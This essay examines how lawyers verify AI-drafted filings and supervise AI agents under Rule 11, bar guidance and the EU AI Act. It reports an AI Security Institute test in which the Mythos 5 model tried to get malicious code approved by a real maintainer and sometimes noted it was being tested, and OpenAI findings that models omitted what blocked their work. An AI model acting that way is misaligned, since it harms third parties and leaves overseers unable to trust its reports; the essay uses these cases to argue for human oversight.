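Much of the vagueness in disclosure rules comes from asking whether someone used AI instead of asking for the information a reader needs. A judge worried about fake cases could ask lawyers to identify any authority that software had suggested. That would cover citations from Copilot in Word but not punctuation changes from Grammarly. It would also cover authorities found through ordinary search engines, unless the judge limited the question to those that appeared in generated text.

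A code reviewer needs to know which parts a model wrote, as Wong's and Ryabitsev's tags would show. The model's name helps only if somebody may later have to trace its code. A lawyer who uses AI to correct a single comma may send the whole brief to an outside company. Linux and *Nature* would not require anyone to report that correction, but a client worried about confidentiality might reasonably want to know which company received the brief and what it may do with it.

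## Checking a document and supervising an agent

New York's courts do not ask how a lawyer wrote a brief, because they rely on the lawyer to check it before signing. In this kind of check, called verification, a person examines a finished product and takes responsibility for it, as they would with anything typed on a word processor. Verification works only if there is a finished product to check before anyone relies on it. An AI agent can email a witness or file a motion before a lawyer has seen any of its work. As well as verifying, its user therefore has to supervise the agent by directing and limiting its work as it happens and reviewing what it did.

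### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every filing, or the party if the party has no lawyer. Besides vouching for the legal arguments, whoever presents the filing certifies three things, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry:

1. They are not filing it for an improper purpose, such as delay.
2. Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
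3. Its denials of the other side's facts also have a reasonable basis.

A judge can sanction a lawyer who breaks this rule, and normally the lawyer's firm too, no matter who or what wrote the text. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), decided under an earlier version of the rule, the Supreme Court held that signers vouch for having applied their own judgment and cannot leave that to a trusted subordinate. A partner who signs a junior's brief unread can therefore be sanctioned if it turns out to be baseless, however reliable the junior has been. The same reasoning applies to a brief written by a chatbot with a good record.

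How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances. A lawyer with one day to respond can do less than a lawyer with a month. But looking up a case takes minutes, so a lawyer who cites one that does not exist has little excuse. Some courts now state the duty to check expressly. The New York State Unified Court System requires lawyers who use AI on a filing to review it carefully. In Florida, anyone who signs a pleading is now treated as stating that they have verified its authorities, including any that AI produced, according to InsideTrack's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*.

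Confirming that a case exists is easy, and a conventional program connected to a legal database could do it. The lawyer must also check whether the case supports the sentence that cites it, whether a later court has overruled it, and whether the brief's facts match the evidence. Omissions are even harder to catch, because reading a draft will not reveal that it leaves out the strongest case against the client. The lawyer has to do some independent research to find that case.

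### Whether people catch the errors

A signature protects the court only if the person signing can find the mistakes, and capable people often miss them. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) gave business problems to 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On one problem, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than consultants without it. The size of the effect is weak evidence about current products, both because of that choice and because GPT-4 is obsolete. But most of the consultants without AI solved the problem, so those with AI presumably could have too, and many of them accepted a wrong answer.

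Better models make fewer mistakes, which may make the remaining ones harder to catch. A lawyer who finds a false citation in every brief will keep checking, but one who has looked up 499 sound citations in a row will be tempted to skip the next.

Models also differ in how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this rate on questions a model cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

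These figures measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first gives about 12 wrong answers and declines to answer eight times. With a rate of 4%, the second gives about one wrong answer and declines 19 times. The second is far easier to check because the user can see where the gaps are. A legal research product that looks up its cases should guess less than a model working from memory, but a lawyer choosing such a product could still reasonably ask the vendor for this rate.

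Some faults are matters of quality, which a reviewer can't find by looking something up. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A firm therefore learns more by grading models' work on a few of its own past assignments than by comparing published scores.

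Epoch also found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. If a lawyer asks a model whether a brief it drafted is good, the answer is likely to be biased. Asking it to find the brief's weakest argument is more useful, because the lawyer can judge the criticism on its merits.

How much to check depends on how the output will be used. Nielsen (2024), a usability expert, gives the example of software sorting a million customer messages. A few hundred mistakes hardly affect the totals, and a person can estimate the error rate from a sample. If 5% of a random sample of 400 are wrong, the rate for the whole set is probably between 3% and 7%. Sampling works badly for a brief, where a single false citation can do the damage. If one of 20 citations is false, checking five at random finds it only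 a quarter of the time:

chance of finding it = citations checked / citations in the brief = 5 / 20 = 25%

Nielsen adds that people make mistakes too, so the software's error rate should be compared with a person's. That comparison is fair when deciding whether to use the software, but it does not excuse a lawyer from looking up a citation, because a false one is unacceptable even if an associate might have made a worse mistake.

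### Answers given in court

A lawyer answering a judge's questions does not have time to verify a chatbot's output. In November 2026, a lawyer in an employment case in southern Illinois consulted a chatbot on his phone to answer nearly everything Judge Nancy Rosenstengel asked at a hearing. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that she found him "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court" and objected that he had not taken time to verify the results. She did not sanction him, but changed her courtroom guidelines to prohibit using AI while presenting arguments at a hearing or trial. The lawyer told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

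Formally, he had treated the chatbot as an instrument. He asked it the questions, spoke its answers, and was responsible for them. He was involved at every step but had no chance to find out whether an answer was right. Judge Rosenstengel responded by restricting how lawyers work in her courtroom, because no later check could help her during the hearing.

Her rule seems broader than her complaint. She distinguished this lawyer's conduct from using AI merely to search the record faster, yet a ban on AI during argument appears to cover that too. But the breadth makes the rule easier to enforce, since a judge can see that a lawyer is using a phone but not what the lawyer is typing. The rule also leaves lawyers free to prepare with AI the night before, when they still have time to check its answers.

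### Limits on an agent while it works

Agents create the same difficulty outside the courtroom, because they can act on their own output before anyone reviews it. Meyers and Adler (2026), the chief executive and the director of AI governance at the law firm Akerman, argue in *Who supervises the system?* that lawyers used to supervise an answer and must now supervise "a system of delegated decisions". The table lists five controls that a lawyer could apply to an agent preparing a brief.

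| Control | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Draft an opposition to this motion, and nothing else | The agent may misread the assignment |
| Permissions | Read one client's folder and search case law, with no access to email or court filing | It may choose the wrong cases |
| Approval points | The lawyer approves the list of arguments, then the finished brief | The lawyer may approve without reading |
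| Log | A record of every search, file opened and failed step | Nobody may read it |
| A way to stop it | The lawyer can end the run and cut off its accounts | Anything already sent stays sent |

An agent's scope is an instruction, which the model may fail to follow. The surrounding program enforces permissions, however, so an agent without access to an email account cannot send a message from it, whatever the model generates.

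In the cybersecurity test where Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code approved, the model involved an outsider, the maintainer of a real software project, before there was any report for a supervisor to check. The UK's AI Security Institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

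The test ran with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off, which is not how a law firm would run an agent. Newer Claude models also attacked less, but they more often said they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Even so, the replays are good evidence that a firm should not rely on instructions when it can withhold the access an agent would need to misbehave.

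Logs matter because an agent's account of its own work may leave things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, the company's programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Suppose an agent writes a brief about a contract that was missing from the client's folder. The brief might read well, and a lawyer checking its citations would find nothing wrong. A log kept by the surrounding program would show that the agent tried to open the contract and failed.

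### California's guidance on agents

California's guidance is the clearest official statement of this approach. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider how lawyers use agents. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) submitted the resulting text to the bar's trustees the following May in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. The guidance's central principle is that a lawyer's duty to oversee a system grows with the system's autonomy.

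The guidance applies this principle to access. An agent connected to a firm's email and document systems could carry information from one client's case into another, so lawyers must limit what it can open and monitor what it does. They must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Because vendors update their models, lawyers must also reassess these systems from time to time.

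Court filings get the strictest treatment. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let AI file documents autonomously or communicate with the court on the lawyer's behalf. An agent could presumably still upload a brief that a lawyer had read and approved, since the lawyer would have decided to file it.

The principle is sensible but incomplete, because autonomy is only one source of danger. A simple program that emails settlement offers at a fixed time has little autonomy but could ruin a client's case, while an agent that reorganizes a lawyer's reading list overnight is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. A lawyer also needs to ask what the system can access and whether anyone could undo its actions.

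### Rules written for assistants

Bar associations have extended an existing rule on supervising others' work to software. Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's model conduct rules makes lawyers responsible for overseeing people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals. As Meyers and Adler recount, in 2012 the association changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in the rule's title, and the comments on the rule came to cover technology-enabled services. The association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies the supervision rules to generative AI. It requires law firms to set AI policies and train their staff to use AI, and says that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

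Florida compared software with assistants more directly. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) holds lawyers responsible for their work product and requires them to have practices for verifying that they use AI ethically. According to JD Supra, it tells lawyers to review AI's work whenever they would have to review a paralegal's. It also forbids them to delegate to AI anything that could count as practicing law, such as negotiating claims.

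A proposed Florida opinion would extend these limits to agents. Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that agents could never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Under the proposal, lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording them. A committee was due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and a final decision was likely in the spring.

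The proposal gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. With broad access, it could have other agents review the lawyer's emails, transcribe meetings, notify attendees and draft agendas. Each of these tasks brings its own risks, and a lawyer who authorized "calendar management" may not have considered any of them. The example supports narrow permissions more strongly than it supports a list of forbidden tasks.

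Florida's ban on delegating judgment is difficult to apply because nearly all legal work involves small judgments. For example, the agent in the fifth brief decides which of 80 search results to read, which requires judgment. If the ban covered such decisions, agents could do very little legal research. The ban makes more sense for decisions that bind the client or are irreversible, such as accepting an offer.

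California's guidance avoids some of the difficulty of treating software as staff. A footnote explains that it generally uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense, unless it refers specifically to the conduct rules on supervision. The guidance bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on the duty of competence. On this view, a lawyer supervises an agent for the same reason a surgeon monitors a machine, without having to treat the agent as a paralegal. Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* notes that the state bar's accompanying proposals would revise the comments to the conduct rules but not the rules themselves.

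The New York State Bar Association also separates checking a document from supervising an agent. Its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, cover verification of AI-assisted work in Guideline 3A, supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems in 9D, and agentic AI and "systems authorized to act" in 9E. Katz (2026) reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that one of the association's stated aims is to keep legal decisions in human hands. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes that the guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules.

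The phrase "authorized to act" is a useful way to separate agents from other software because a firm can check a system's settings to see what it has authorized, whereas nobody can look up whether the system reasons or has intentions. By this criterion, a product can also change categories. A chatbot that only drafts text needs verification, but it needs supervision once someone connects it to an email account.

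Other proposals concentrate on documents. In August 2026 a committee of the New York City Bar concluded that AI may assist legal work but cannot replace professional judgment, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The committee proposed five factors for lawyers to weigh when using AI on transactional documents. Clio's *Beyond the NYC Bar's AI Framework* objects that this approach considers AI use one document at a time and does not address how to oversee a whole workflow. The objection is right, although Clio sells software to law firms and has an interest in workflows. A lawyer could make sound decisions about five contracts and still not know whether an agent had copied terms from one client's contract into another's.

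### Interns, copilots and digital employees

Everyday names for AI also suggest how to oversee it. Nielsen traces the idea of AI as an eager intern to articles that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, wrote in May 2023. Calling AI an intern encourages people to check its work closely, which was good advice for the models of the time. The Florida Bar likewise warned that lawyers who rely on generative AI run many of the risks of relying on inexperienced help.

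Calling AI an intern misleads people about what errors to expect. An intern's mistakes usually look like a beginner's, and the supervisor usually knows more than the intern, but neither is reliably true of a model and its user. Interns also learn from corrections and remember them, which a model may not. By late 2024, Nielsen thought the comparison was holding users back, and suggested also treating AI as a coworker, a teacher or a coach.

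In coaching, the lawyer writes the brief and asks the software to criticize it, which reverses the usual direction of checking. A bad criticism does no harm unless it persuades the lawyer, who already knows the argument, so this is a fairly safe way to use a model that makes mistakes. But it saves less time, because the lawyer still does the writing.

The name of Microsoft's assistant, "Copilot", suggests that the user is in command, which fits the company's position that users are responsible for reviewing what its legal tools produce. But an airline's copilot is a licensed pilot, trained to speak up when the captain makes a mistake and able to land the plane if the captain collapses. Users who expect that much from software may assume that all is well when it reports no problem, but OpenAI's tests show that software can fail to mention a missing file.

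Companies that call an agent a "digital employee" may supervise it better in some ways. Employees have their own logins, a manager and limited access, and somebody disables their accounts when they leave, all of which suits an agent. The name is a less useful guide to how far to trust an agent. Firms give an employee broad, lasting access partly because the employee has a reputation and a livelihood to protect. An agent, as Meyers and Adler put it, has "no license to lose". It also works faster than any employee, so one misunderstanding could produce hundreds of wrong emails within hours.

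### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

European law prescribes oversight for some software regardless of what people call it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. They also include systems that help judges research and interpret the law, though a lawyer's drafting program would not normally count. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

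- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act's oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it, which is a broader set of factors than in California's guidance.

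Article 14 combines verification with supervision, but not every requirement helps in every case. A stop button is useful when an agent is sending emails, but not when a recruiter is looking at a low score. The recruiter needs enough time to read the application and enough authority to disagree. Being aware of bias may not help much either. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, warning people in advance did not stop their opinions from shifting. An employer would learn more about whether its recruiters exercise judgment by measuring how much the scores affect their decisions.

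The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, two competent people must generally confirm it separately. Two readers catch more errors than one if they work independently. If each catches 80% of errors and the errors they miss are unrelated, only 4% get past both, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In practice, the second reader may relax because the first has already approved the work, and both may find the same errors convincing.

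### The last two briefs

When a chatbot drafts a brief from a prompt, the lawyer can manage most of the risks by checking the draft. The lawyer reads it, looks up every authority, compares the facts with the client's file and searches for cases it leaves out. If the draft is hopeless, the lawyer can discard it before anyone outside the firm sees it. Confidentiality is the exception, because the provider receives the prompt before there is a draft to check. The lawyer therefore has to choose a suitable product and decide what to enter into it beforehand.

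Verifying the text is not enough when an agent researches, drafts and files a brief. A lawyer who checks the brief after filing might be able to withdraw a false citation, but the judge and the opponent may already have read it. Even if the agent stops before filing, the brief does not show which searches the agent ran, which files it failed to open or what it sent to other companies.

The lawyer might also count as having signed what the agent files. Under the federal civil rules, a filing made through a person's electronic account counts as signed by that person if they authorized it and their name is in the signature block. A lawyer who had given an agent the account and told it to file when ready would find it hard to deny authorizing the filing. Denying it would not help much, because the filing would then be unsigned, and the court would strike it unless someone promptly corrected the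 omission. The lawyer could therefore have certified, under Rule 11, the results of an inquiry that no person made.

The simplest remedy is to take away the agent's permission to file. The lawyer can then verify the brief as if a chatbot had drafted it, and use the log to look for problems that are not visible in the text. Requiring the lawyer's approval after the agent lists its arguments and authorities would also help, because correcting a misunderstanding then takes less work than rewriting a finished brief.

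It is better to let an agent search freely and require approval only for steps that affect other people or are irreversible. If the agent asks permission before each of 60 searches, the lawyer will soon click "approve" out of habit, and may do the same when the 61st request is to email the opposing side.

### What supervision costs

Checking and supervising use up some of the time that AI saves:

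time saved = time to write the brief unaided − (time to instruct + time to supervise + time to check and correct)

The table applies this formula to a brief that would take 12 hours to research and write by hand. The figures, in hours, are invented. They assume that looking up each of 20 authorities takes 12 minutes, and that the agent's draft needs less revision because the agent worked from the client's file.

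| Task | Drafted from a prompt | One brief by an agent | Each of ten similar briefs by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Setting up access | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Giving approvals and reading the log | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Looking up authorities | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Checking facts and revising | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Saved | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

With these figures, an agent saves less time than a chatbot on a single brief and about the same on a series. Different assumptions would change the ranking. For example, an agent that did much better research might cut the revision to half an hour. But looking up the authorities takes four hours whichever software found them, so greater autonomy alone does not save that time. Lawyers are tempted to skip the lookup because doing so would nearly double the saving from the chatbot, to 8.5 hours.

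Billing rules affect that temptation. The New York State Bar Association has told lawyers not to charge clients for time that AI saved or time spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. California's guidance lets lawyers charge for the hours they spend writing prompts and reviewing the output, so a firm that bills by the hour gets paid for checking. California's guidance also suggests that lawyers consider flat fees, which are easier for clients to predict. But under a flat fee, every hour of checking reduces the firm's profit, so clients who agree to one might reasonably ask who will check the citations.

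Firms can also make verification impossible by allowing too little time for it. An associate with 20 minutes to review a brief that cites 20 cases has one minute per case, which is barely enough to confirm that each one exists. California's guidance makes managing lawyers responsible for policies and training on AI. It also forbids junior lawyers from using AI in a way that breaches their own duties, even if a supervisor tells them to. An associate given too little time to check the citations would therefore have grounds to ask for more.
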